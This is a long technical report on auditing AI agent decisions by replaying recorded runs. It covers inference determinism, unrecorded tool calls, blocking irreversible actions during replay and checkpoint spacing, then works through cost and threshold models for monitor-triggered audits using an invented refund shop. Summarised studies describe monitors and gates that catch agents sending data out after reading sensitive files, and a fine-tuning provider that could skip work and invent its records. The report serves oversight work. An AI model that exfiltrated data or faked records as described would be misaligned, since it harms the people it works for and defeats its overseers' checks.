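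A counterfactual replay must switch from playback to a live run partway through, and SymTrace, the recorder built for *Repair or Resample?*, can do this. It hooks into the agent framework and saves each model and tool response, along with the order of events and their dependencies. During playback, it returns a saved response only if the request matches the record in position and content.

The researchers tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs by teams of agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the temperature at zero. Complete re-runs reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and SymTrace replays 81% of the time. The failure recurred in all three attempts in 41% of cases with complete re-runs and 52% with SymTrace. Restoring the first part of a run helps, but an auditor who wants to study a particular failure still can't count on seeing it again.

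### Calls that nobody recorded

In a fresh re-run with recorded tool responses, the model may make a tool call that the original run did not. Suppose the refund agent originally looked up only the order, but this time it also requests the courier's delivery photo. The record has no response to return. This will happen often, because agents tend to vary their tool calls between runs. A recorder that requires the original sequence would therefore stop many re-runs before they finish.

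The simplest rule is to stop the replay at the first mismatch, as SymTrace does. The PyPI recorder counts a mismatch as a divergence. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), which audits the repair of contract-checking software, is similarly strict. It counts a replay as supported only when the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on, which excludes any change that needs a new model response.

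Stopping a re-run at an unrecorded call avoids invented evidence, but it can bias the audit. Suppose the shop makes 100 re-runs and 30 of them stop. Of the 70 that finish, 63 agree with the original, so agreement appears to be 90%. If only half of the 30 would have agreed, the true figure is 78%. In the runs that stop, the agent investigated differently, so these runs are the most likely to have reached a different decision. The shop should therefore count them as a separate outcome.

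Another option is to send unmatched calls to the live service. This is reasonable for a delivery photo, which doesn't change, but not for an account balance. Approximate matching, which is on agrepl's roadmap, would return the saved response to a similar request. That could be harmless if the two requests differ only in spacing, but badly misleading if they differ by one digit of an order number. A frozen copy of the environment is safer than either. With a copy of the order database from the time of the first run, the shop can answer queries the agent didn't make then. The copy takes more storage than a list of responses, and it covers only the systems the shop can copy.

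### Models that change or do not repeat themselves

Once a provider withdraws an old model, the shop can still play back its recorded cases, but it can't re-run them with that model. It can use a newer model instead, but a disagreement may then come from the change of model rather than an error in the case. While both versions are available, the shop can run a few hundred cases on each and measure how often the decisions differ.

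Even an unchanged model may give different outputs for the same input, because of the rounding differences described earlier. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave identical results every time, so the chip itself was not behaving randomly. According to the passage that Willison quotes from the post, the variation comes from the load on the server, which changes the batch size.

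The lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted this approach. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM, another such program, uses it too.

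Speed is the main drawback. *LLM-42* found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch then had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) measured slowdowns of up to 36 times for individual matrix multiplications. It instead pads batches to a standard shape, because most fast kernels already give a request the same result at any position in a batch of that shape.

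Fixing the kernels is not enough either, because the serving software may split a long prompt differently or reuse cached work, which changes what the kernels receive (*Vosti*, 2026). Moving to another type of chip can also change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) made the linear layers, a major component, match bit for bit across three generations of Nvidia chips, but these layers are only part of a model. Without special measures, small differences remain. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong repeated inference on a fixed model and input 20 times, and four of the repeats differed from the first output.

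Most operators rent their models and can't control any of this. Exact repetition is also of limited use for auditing, because an unmodified re-run can expose an error only if the agent's decision can vary between runs. If the shop restored everything and ran the model deterministically with the same seed, the agent would refuse the refund every time, whether or not the refusal was right.

Determinism lets an auditor check that a record is genuine, because the same inputs must produce the same output. In a counterfactual replay, any difference between the two runs must come from the operator's change, at least for that seed, so there is less need for paired placebos. An operator with a deterministic server can still look for errors by running the case with several new seeds and saving each seed.

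### Changed data and repeated actions

*Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts what a run depends on into three classes. The first is deterministic calculations, such as the number of days since delivery, which an operator can recompute. The second is data that can change but that an operator can save, such as a database row or a policy document. The third is anything that varies and that nobody captured, which a replay can't reproduce. *Proof of Execution* also warns that a faithful replay is only consistent with its own record and doesn't show that the outside world is still the same.

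The shop therefore has to choose between old and current data. Suppose the courier's system showed a parcel as delivered on Monday, the agent refused a refund, and on Wednesday the courier corrected the entry to "lost". A re-run on Monday's data tests whether the agent decided well with what it had, while a re-run on Wednesday's data tests whether the customer should get the refund now. If the second re-run grants the refund, the shop should pay it but shouldn't count the case as an error by the agent.

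Actions are more dangerous than stale data because a replay could carry them out again. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. The paper studies what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working, but the classes also suit replay. The last column of the table applies them to the shop.

| Class | Effect on the outside world | Example | What to do in a replay |
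|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Looking up an order | Allow it, on saved data |
| Reversible | Exactly undoable | Setting a flag on an account | Run it on a copy and reset the copy afterwards |
| Compensable | Not undoable, but a later action can make up for it | Emailing a customer | Block it and return a simulated response |
| Irreversible | No acceptable remedy | A settled payment | Block it and return a simulated response |

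Khatchadourian recommends resetting the simulated state between replays of the same case. Otherwise, if the shop's first re-run marks the order as refunded in the copied database, the second will find that refund and may refuse the request because of it.

When a call in the re-run matches one in the original run, the simulated service should return the recorded response. If the real payment service declined a refund because the card had expired, a simulated one that always reports success will make the re-run diverge from the original.

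The shared identifier that Jarmak describes stops a worker from paying twice when it retries a crashed step, but connecting an audit to the payment service is still unsafe. A re-run may propose a refund of £40 where the original paid £25. If the re-run uses the same identifier and the service returns the old confirmation, the agent continues as though it had paid £40. If the re-run uses a new identifier, the customer gets a second payment.

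### How often to save a checkpoint

To restart a long run at step 34, an operator can restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the complete state) from just before that step, or restore an earlier one and replay the steps in between. Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage and slows the original run, but it shortens replays.

Detailed figures on this trade come from an audit of model training, not of agents. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, consider a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on the client's data. The provider could skip some of the work and invent the records. In their system, the provider saves a checkpoint every g steps and commits to its records before learning which steps the auditor will check. The auditor then recomputes those steps and compares the results. The cost of checking a set of steps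 Q is

C(Q) = t_start + Σ (t_restore,i + r_i · t_step + t_check,i), summed over each step i in Q.

Here t_start is the time to start the audit, t_restore,i is the time to restore the checkpoints that step i needs, r_i is the number of training steps to recompute, t_step is the time to recompute each one, and t_check,i is the time for the remaining checks. For a model with 7 billion parameters, restoring a checkpoint took about 0.1 seconds and recomputing a step took about 3.6 seconds, so r_i affects the total time most. Auditing a randomly chosen step requires recomputing (g + 1)/2 steps on average, including the chosen step.

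Xia and colleagues used their measured times to estimate how different spacings would affect a 200-step training run with ten steps selected for audit.

| Steps between checkpoints | Time spent saving, as a share of training time | Steps recomputed | Recomputation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79% | 10 | 35 s |
| 2 | 2.39% | 16 | 54 s |
| 5 | 0.96% | 28 | 96 s |
| 10 | 0.48% | 47 | 163 s |
| 20 | 0.24% | 86 | 297 s |

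They chose a spacing of five to keep saving below 2% of training time. The table counts overlapping steps once, but their auditor handled each target separately and also rechecked some earlier intervals. As a result, it recomputed 395 steps when it checked every step of a 100-step run.

The best spacing also depends on how often audits happen. Saving one checkpoint takes about 0.048 times as long as a training step. If a monitor triggers an audit in a share p of runs, and a second of saving costs as much as a second of recomputation, the expected cost per run, measured in training steps, is about

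0.048 × 200/g + p × 10 × (g + 1)/2.

An operator should save less often when alarms are rarer. If every run gets an audit, saving at every step has the lowest total overhead. If 6.5% of runs get one, which is the share of the shop's cases that raise an alarm, the best spacing is five or six steps. At 1%, it is about 14 steps.

Xia and colleagues also tried something close to monitor-triggered replay. They ranked training steps by unusual changes in the reported loss (the model's training error) and in the size of each update, then checked the most suspicious steps more heavily. They compared this with picking steps at random, giving both methods the same 90% chance of selecting a bad step. When the provider had used the wrong learning rate, ranking cut the median audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When the provider had skipped updates, none of the skipped steps ranked as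 suspicious and the audit took 38% longer than with random selection, so a monitor based on the wrong signs can make an audit slower. To set the number of checks, the researchers used their knowledge of which steps were bad, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

The figures for checkpoint spacing don't carry over directly to agents. Xia and colleagues recomputed 2,100 training steps on matching hardware and software, and every one reproduced the original exactly. This required deterministic arithmetic, which accounted for nearly all of a 13 to 50% increase in the 7-billion-parameter model's running time, while record-keeping added less than 1%. An agent re-run from a checkpoint with live model calls would probably take a different path before it reached the step in question, so it has to replay recorded responses up to that step, which is fast. For agents, most of the overhead is more likely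 to come from copying the databases and files that the agent can change. The shop could save those before each action that alters them and rely on recorded responses in between.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but probably not the shop's refund agent. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system's operation and the system after its sale. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

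These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

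None of these articles requires a record that someone could run again. Article 12 doesn't mention seeds, saved tool responses or copies of the environment. Its most specific list applies to remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A company could comply by logging when its agent rejected an applicant and who reviewed the decision, and still be unable to replay the case.

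## The cost of one audited decision

The shop pays to store its records, score every case with a monitor, re-run the cases the monitor flags, compare the results, and have people settle disagreements. Customers may have to wait while this happens. The shop also bears the loss from every wrong decision the audit misses. Those losses are often the largest cost, so an audit that costs less to run can cost more overall.

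### A cost model from business process monitoring

Researchers who study business processes drew up a similar account before companies used language-model agents. Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, considered software that follows cases such as loan applications, predicts which will end badly, and raises an alarm so that a worker can step in. Their model has four quantities:

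- The cost of intervention, c_in, is what stepping in costs, such as the staff time and postage for a reminder to a taxpayer.
- The cost of the undesired outcome, c_out, is what the bad ending costs, such as a debt collector's fee.
- The cost of compensation, c_com, is the harm from an unnecessary intervention. A bank that blocks a genuine card may lose the customer.
- The mitigation effectiveness, eff, is the share of c_out that the intervention avoids.

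The cost of a case then depends on whether it would have ended badly and whether the software raised an alarm.

| | Would end badly | Would end well |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | c_in + (1 − eff) × c_out | c_in + c_com |
| No alarm | c_out | 0 |

Let B be the number of alarms on cases that would end badly, and G the number on cases that would end well. The alarms save money only if

B × (eff × c_out − c_in) > G × (c_in + c_com).

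The right side can't be negative, so eff × c_out, the amount that intervening can save, must exceed c_in, the cost of intervening. Otherwise, even a perfect monitor gives no net benefit.

Teinemaa and colleagues tested the model on four event logs, covering loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits. The cheapest policy was never to raise an alarm when the bad outcome cost the same as the intervention, and to raise one on every case when it cost many times more. Between those extremes, it was cheapest to raise alarms on only some cases.

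In a replay audit, the intervention is the re-run and the undesired outcome is an uncorrected error. Compensation includes the time a person spends on a correct decision because the runs disagreed. Effectiveness corresponds to the correction rate, r, the probability that replaying a wrong case leads to its correction. The 2018 model omits the monitor's running cost, which the shop pays on every case. It also assumes that a worker acts on every alarm, however many there are.

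### The price of a re-run

Model providers charge by the token, with separate rates for what the model reads (input) and writes (output). In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 to decide a refund case. The input costs $0.08 and the output $0.02, so one re-run costs $0.10 and three cost $0.30.

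The cost of one audited decision can vary a hundredfold with the choice of model. The table adds rates from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and from OpenAI's rate table for its other models.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | $0.10 |
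| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |

A small model can therefore serve as a cheap monitor. Haiku 5.5 could read a text as long as the whole refund case for a quarter of a cent. But its price rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, so a monitor for long transcripts may cost much more than an estimate based on the lower rate.

A case's input is larger than its transcript because the agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model in every round. If the refund case starts with 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 a round, its five prompts contain 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, which adds up to 20,000 tokens of input for a conversation of about 6,000. A 50-round run that grows at the same rate uses 1,325,000 input tokens and costs $5.50, which is 55 times as much as the five-round case.

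Caching removes most of this repetition. The provider keeps the text it has already processed and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $5 and reading them back costs $0.20. If every call after the first finds the earlier conversation in the cache, the two runs cost:

| | 5 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without caching | $0.10 | $5.50 |
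| With caching | $0.05 | $0.71 |

Long agent sessions read mostly from the cache. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports the token use from its own production, in which an agent built and operated the test software. Over eight days, the agent read 1.66 billion tokens, 97.1% of them from the cache. It read 437 tokens for every one it wrote. At Opus 5.5's rates, that input would cost about $570 with caching and $6,600 without.

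A replay that misses the cache can therefore cost far more than the original run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* compared two agent programs, pi and Claude Code, doing the same job on the same model service. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the service supplied different shares of their input from its cache. An operator should check the cached share on the replay's bill before assuming that the replay will cost the same as the original.

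The cost of a replay also depends on when it runs, because a cached conversation expires after five minutes, or after an hour if the operator pays $8 per million tokens to store it. For a replay the next morning, the operator has to pay for storage again. Re-runs made in quick succession can share the cache for any text they have in common.

### The price of restarting partway

Restarting a long run near its end saves less than the number of skipped rounds suggests, because the model still has to process the history. Suppose the shop restarts the 50-round run at round 41. It skips 80% of the rounds, but even with caching the last ten cost $0.38, or 53% of the cost of a complete run. More than half of that pays for writing the first prompt's 42,000 tokens to the cache. A second restart from the same point costs $0.18 if those tokens are still in the cache. Three restarts would cost $0.73,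 compared with $2.13 for three complete runs.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of saving while studying a different decision. They wanted to predict how much harm a coding agent would do if a new safety gate refused its riskiest commands and let it try again. They could not predict this from a log of 7,200 runs, because it contained no refusals. They restored only the runs that the new gate would have blocked and continued them from the saved states. For two versions of the gate, this led to the same decision as a live test and used half as many agent calls, excluding those that produced the log.

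Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch processing of requests that can wait. An agent needs the answer to each request before it can send the next, so a five-round replay would need five batches in sequence. Batching suits the monitor better, as long as the verdict isn't urgent, because the monitor can score a finished transcript in one call.

Even with a fixed price per token, the cost of a particular replay is uncertain. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that a coding agent's most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as its cheapest on the same problem. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites evidence that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, so the cases a monitor flags may cost more than average to replay. The same paper cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent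 spent extra rounds looking for the missing information. Trimming a replay's inputs may therefore not save money, and it would also change the case being audited.

### Four policies for the shop

The shop's 10,000 daily cases include 200 wrong ones, and its monitor raises 650 alarms, of which 160 are real. In our invented costs, the monitor costs $0.005 a case, three re-runs cost $0.30, a human review costs $4, and each uncorrected error costs $40. Replay leads a reviewer to correct 60% of the wrong cases, with one review each. In 5% of the right cases, the runs disagree and the case also goes to a reviewer, who upholds the original decision. Comparing decisions takes a few lines of code, so its direct cost is close to zero.

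The table compares four policies: no audit, replaying every case, replaying 650 cases picked at random, and replaying the 650 cases the monitor flagged.

| Daily amount | No audit | Every case | Random 650 | Monitor's 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cases replayed | 0 | 200 | 13 | 160 |
| Right cases replayed | 0 | 9,800 | 637 | 490 |
| Errors corrected (60%) | 0 | 120 | 7.8 | 96 |
| Errors remaining | 200 | 80 | 192.2 | 104 |
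| Monitor | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| Re-runs | $0 | $3,000 | $195 | $195 |
| Reviews of wrong cases | $0 | $480 | $31 | $384 |
| Reviews of right cases | $0 | $1,960 | $127 | $98 |
| Loss from remaining errors | $8,000 | $3,200 | $7,688 | $4,160 |
| **Total** | **$8,000** | **$8,640** | **$8,042** | **$4,887** |

Replaying every case corrects the most errors but costs more than having no audit. The shop spends $5,440 on re-runs and reviews to correct 120 errors, or $45.33 each, while an uncorrected error costs $40. The random sample costs the same per correction because it applies the same policy to fewer cases. With the monitor, the shop spends $727 to correct 96 errors, or $7.57 each.

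Cost per audited decision would rank the two replay policies in the wrong order. It is $0.54 when the shop replays every decision and $1.12 when it replays only those the monitor flags. The second figure is higher because flagged decisions are wrong more often and so need a reviewer more often.

The comparison rule changes the total cost by changing how many of the cases the agent got right are sent to reviewers. Khatchadourian's data-repair agent reached different decisions across three runs on 16% of cases. If the shop's re-runs disagreed with the original on 16% of the cases the agent got right, instead of 5%, the total would rise to $5,103 with the monitor and to $12,952 if the shop replayed every case.

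The shop could also skip the re-runs and send all 650 alarms to reviewers. The monitor and the reviews would cost $2,650, and the 40 errors that the monitor misses would add $1,600. If the reviewers recognised every error they saw, the total would be $4,250, which is less than the replay policy costs. Replay becomes cheaper if they recognise fewer than 90% of those errors. They may well fall below that rate, since a person reading one transcript can't see that an address belongs to another customer. The shop may also lack the staff to review every alarm. At six minutes a review, 650 alarms take 65 hours a day, compared with 12 hours for the cases that remain after replay.

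### Changing the loss and the correction rate

The $40 loss is the least certain figure in the example, because it covers complaints and lost customers as well as the refund. The next table varies only the loss.

| Loss per error | No audit | Every case | Random 650 | Monitor's 650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1,000 | $5,840 | $1,315 | $1,247 |
| $40 | $8,000 | $8,640 | $8,042 | $4,887 |
| $100 | $20,000 | $13,440 | $19,574 | $11,127 |
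| $400 | $80,000 | $37,440 | $77,234 | $42,327 |

If an error costs the shop less than $7.57, the shop should not audit. Between $7.57 and about $196, it should replay only the decisions the monitor flags. Above $196, replaying everything is cheapest, because it corrects 24 more errors a day for an extra $4,713. A shop selling phone cases and a bank approving mortgages could therefore need different policies even if their agents and monitors were identical.

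The correction rate matters as much. This table keeps the loss at $40, so having no audit still costs $8,000.

| Correction rate | Every case | Random 650 | Monitor's 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,240 | $8,276 | $7,767 |
| 30% | $10,800 | $8,182 | $6,615 |
| 60% | $8,640 | $8,042 | $4,887 |
| 90% | $6,480 | $7,901 | $3,159 |

With the monitor, the audit pays for itself once it corrects about 6% of the wrong cases it replays, compared with 69% when every case is replayed. The correction rate can't exceed the share of errors that the re-runs expose. If 70% of the shop's errors recur in all three re-runs, the rate is at most 30% and the total cost is at least $6,615. The audit would still save money, but less than half as much as in the original example.

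All these totals hold only if reviewers never overturn a correct decision. They are also averages, so they don't show which individual cases are worth replaying.

### What measured audits cost

Published costs for monitor-triggered re-runs of whole cases are scarce, but two related audits give an idea of what the cheaper stages cost.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that break a rule only because of what happened earlier in the case. For example, sending an order notification is harmless unless the agent has attached it to the wrong customer's contact details. A checker that saw only the final action caught 9% of 100 such violations. An auditor, usually the small model GPT-4o-mini, caught 96% when it also received the earlier steps and the relevant records. It wrongly flagged 6% of matching cases in which the same action was allowed.

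Cong and colleagues then audited four weeks of records from a company's marketing agent. When the auditor flagged an action, they replayed it in a sandbox, an isolated copy with no outside effects, and used fixed rules to determine whether it broke a policy. The audit took a median of 430 milliseconds, and 1.9 seconds or longer in 5% of cases. It cost $0.0028 per audited action.

These figures don't cover a fresh re-run, because the sandbox replayed one action without having the agent decide again. A comparison of monitors lists the same 430 milliseconds and $0.0028 for the auditor's single model call, so the sandbox stage apparently has no separate price. The figures do support the shop's assumption of half a cent for a monitor. At $0.0028 a case, scoring all 10,000 would cost $28 a day.

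Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured what an operator gains and loses by auditing selectively. Their system uses a gate, a set of rules that flags suspicious actions, such as sending data outside the company after reading a sensitive file. When the gate raises an alarm, Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspects the preceding steps before the action goes ahead, but the system does not re-run the agent. They tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace agents, 81 of them unsafe.

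| | Inspect every action | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The gate cut tokens by 69%, slightly less than the 71% cut in inspections, because the actions it selected took more tokens than average to inspect. At Sonnet 5.5's list prices, with all uncached input charged at the base rate, the cost falls from about $0.07 to $0.023 a run.

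At the same rates, the gate would save the shop about $470 a day in tokens. It would miss 17 more of the shop's 200 errors, at a cost of almost $700, but it would also spare reviewers 578 false alarms, worth about $2,300. The gate would therefore save money overall only because it reduces false alarms, and the evidence for that reduction is weak. The false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 5.9%, a difference of four runs among 68 safe ones. On a separate validation set, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of safe runs, twice as many as the gate before tuning.

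The detection rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's safety filters refused some of the inspection requests, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Of the tuned gate's 59 detections, 14 depended on counting refusals this way. Without them, the gate's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

### What has to wait for the audit

A replay delays the customer only when the shop can't undo the action. The shop can send a refusal at once and still pay the customer later if the re-runs disagree. A payment that it can't recover has to wait until the re-runs finish and a reviewer settles any disagreement. If the shop replays the decision after paying, the result may help improve the agent, but the money is gone and the correction rate for that case is close to zero.

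Cong and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which actions with effects outside the company wait for the audit and the operator checks lower-risk internal ones later or by sampling. Whether the shop should hold an email depends on how embarrassing a mistake would be.

An average delay can be much shorter than the wait in a minority of cases. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that passed 31.1% of its 12,439 cases to a language model for a second opinion, without a re-run. The mean decision time rose from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds, which is about 21 extra seconds per reviewed case, and the slowest 5% took at least 22.8 seconds. The review doubled the mean cost, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.0041.

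For the shop, human review will probably cause most of the delay. Suppose half of its alarms concern payments, three simultaneous re-runs take a minute, a reviewer takes four hours to settle a case, and each hour a payment waits costs the shop $0.50 in goodwill. Holding 325 payments for a minute each would then cost less than $3 a day, compared with about $120 a day for holding the roughly 60 that need a reviewer.

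Delay also reduces the value of a correction. In the unemployment example from Teinemaa and colleagues, an agency can rarely recover benefits it has already overpaid, so a correction's effectiveness is the share of the overpayment not yet paid. If an overpayment would run for ten months, an alarm after four months can prevent 60% of it, and an alarm after eight months only 20%.

The shop can use the same reasoning to decide how much to pay for speed. If it could run its replays overnight at half price, it would save $97.50 a day, but the saving would disappear if waiting until morning made each of the 96 corrections worth about a dollar less. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5 for up to 2.5 times the output speed. Using it for the 325 held payments would add $97.50 a day to shorten a wait that costs less than $3, so the shop would do better to spend the money on faster reviews.

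## Setting the alarm threshold

The shop can use daily totals to compare whole policies, but it has to decide on replays case by case. The break-even threshold, π*, is the failure probability at which a replay neither gains nor loses money. It follows from the same costs as the daily totals.

### The break-even failure probability

Suppose a reviewer settles any disagreement between the original run and the replay. A replay costs c, a review costs h and an uncorrected error costs L. If the original result is wrong, the replay leads to a correction with probability r. If the original result is right, the runs still disagree with probability f, and the operator pays for a review that changes nothing.

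Without a replay, a case with failure probability π has an expected cost of πL. With a replay, the expected cost is

c + π·(r·h + (1 − r)·L) + (1 − π)·f·h.

Here c pays for the replay, the part multiplied by π is the cost of a wrong case (a review if the shop corrects the error, the full loss if it doesn't), and the part multiplied by 1 − π pays for needless reviews. Setting the two expected costs equal and solving for π gives

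π* = (c + f·h) / (r·(L − h) + f·h).

In the shop's example, c is $0.30, h is $4, L is $40, r is 60% and f is 5%. The numerator is $0.50 and the denominator is $21.80, so π* is 2.3%. The average failure probability is only 2%, so replaying every case loses about 6 cents per case, or $640 a day.

The formula leaves out reviews in which the reviewer sees a wrong case but fails to correct it. If the runs disagreed in 80% of wrong cases and the reviewer corrected three quarters of those, including the omitted reviews would raise π* only to 2.4%.

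The shop can also express the threshold as odds. Replaying a right case costs $0.50 on average, and replaying a wrong one saves $21.30, which is 42.6 times as much. The shop should therefore replay a case when the odds that it is wrong are better than 1 to 42.6. Medical researchers use this reasoning to decide whom to treat. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

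Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false ones, with the false ones weighted by the odds at the threshold. For the shop's monitor this gives 160 − 490/42.6, or 148.5, which is equivalent to catching 148.5 wrong cases with no false alarms. At $21.30 each, that is worth $3,163 a day before subtracting the monitor's own cost of $50. Replaying every case gives 200 − 9,800/42.6, or about −30, and replaying none gives zero. According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a classifier adds value only if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. The shop's monitor meets this test because its net benefit is higher than that of replaying every case or none.

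If the correction rate r falls from 60% to 20%, the threshold π* rises from 2.3% to 6.8%. The comparison rule also affects the threshold, because it largely determines f. If the runs disagreed on 16% of correct cases instead of 5%, π* would rise from 2.3% to 4.2%. The broad rule that flagged 75.7% of clean traffic in Xu's tests would raise it to 13.5%. A narrower rule lowers f, but it may also lower r by missing real errors.

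### Replacing the result without a reviewer

The shop could instead let the re-run overrule the original automatically. This saves the cost of reviews, but it turns some right answers into wrong ones. Let d be the disruption rate, the probability that replaying a right case makes it wrong, and let D be the loss when that happens. The break-even threshold becomes

π* = (c + d·D) / (r·L + d·D).

If the shop replaces the original whenever the runs disagree, the disruption rate d equals the 5% rate of disagreement on right cases. With D at $40 and r still at 60%, replaying a right case costs $2.30 on average, which raises π* to 8.8%. For automatic replacement to match the 2.3% threshold, d would have to be below about 0.6%.

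With these figures, though, automatic replacement becomes cheaper than review once the probability that a case is wrong, π, exceeds 43%. This assumes that the re-run gives the right answer in every case the reviewer would have corrected, which the shop would have to check.

### Turning a score into a probability

A monitor's raw score is usually not a probability, so the shop can't compare it directly with π*. The shop's alarm goes off at a score of 0.6, yet only a quarter of its alarms are real failures. Suppose the low and high settings described earlier correspond to scores of 0.4 and 0.8. The differences in alarms and in failures caught between the settings then give the failure probability in each range of scores.

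| Score | Cases a day | Wrong cases | Failure probability | Average gain from a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 7,850 | 10 | 0.1% | −$0.47 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% | −$0.06 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 432 | 40 | 9.3% | $1.52 |
| Above 0.8 | 218 | 120 | 55% | $11.50 |

The shop should replay the cases that score above 0.6. If it mistook scores for probabilities, it would replay every case above 0.023, possibly most of the day's cases.

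Calibration converts scores into probabilities. The shop checks a sample of cases at every score level, including cases that raised no alarm, and records the share that were wrong at each level. It can use these shares directly or fit a curve to them. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits steps that never go down as the score rises.

The sample has to reflect how rare errors are. If half the cases in the shop's sample are wrong, the estimated odds of an error at every score will be 49 times too high, and a score that seems to mean a 50% chance of error will really mean a 2% chance. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) addresses a similar problem in medical studies that don't sample patients evenly.

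Estimates of the failure probability near the threshold will be rough. If the shop checks 400 cases scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, too large to tell 2% from 2.3%. But a mistake there would cost little, since replaying every case in that range would lose only $96 a day. A change in the agent's error rate matters more. If it doubled to 4% and the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, the failure probability in that range would also double to 4%, and replaying those cases would start to save more than it costs.

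### Lower thresholds for higher stakes

Because L is in the bottom of the fraction, a larger loss lowers the threshold. The next table keeps the other costs the same.

| Loss per error | π* if r is 60% | π* if r is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 13.2% | 35.7% |
| $40 | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| $100 | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| $400 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The shop therefore shouldn't use one threshold for every refund. A potential loss of $400 justifies a replay once the chance of an error reaches 1 in 400, while a potential loss of $10 justifies one only if the chance is above about 1 in 8. With a single threshold of 2.3%, the shop would miss many expensive errors and spend money replaying refunds where an error would cost little.

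High stakes lower the threshold only while the shop can still correct the error, so they don't justify replaying a payment the shop has already made and can't recover.

L also depends on whose loss the shop counts. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (2025) notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for the same treatment. A customer who loses $200 through a wrong refusal would want a lower threshold than a shop that counts only the cost of handling the complaint.

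### Choosing cases when replay capacity is fixed

Suppose the shop can replay only 300 cases a day instead of every case above the threshold. It should replay all 218 cases that score above 0.8 and 82 of the 432 that score between 0.6 and 0.8. Replaying the other 350 would have gained an average of $1.52 per case, or about $530 a day, so the shop could pay up to $1.52 extra for each additional replay.

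When cases differ in more than their scores, the shop should rank them by their expected net benefit:

π·r·(L − h) − c − (1 − π)·f·h.

The five cases in this table are invented. The last case has 50 rounds, and its three re-runs cost $2.13 and take ten times as long as those of a normal case.

| Case | π | L | r | Net benefit | Net benefit per unit of running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy misreading that usually recurs | 90% | $40 | 5% | $1.30 | $1.30 |
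| Small refund | 50% | $10 | 60% | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Ordinary refund | 30% | $40 | 60% | $6.04 | $6.04 |
| Large refund | 5% | $400 | 60% | $11.39 | $11.39 |
| Long investigation | 30% | $100 | 60% | $15.01 | $1.50 |

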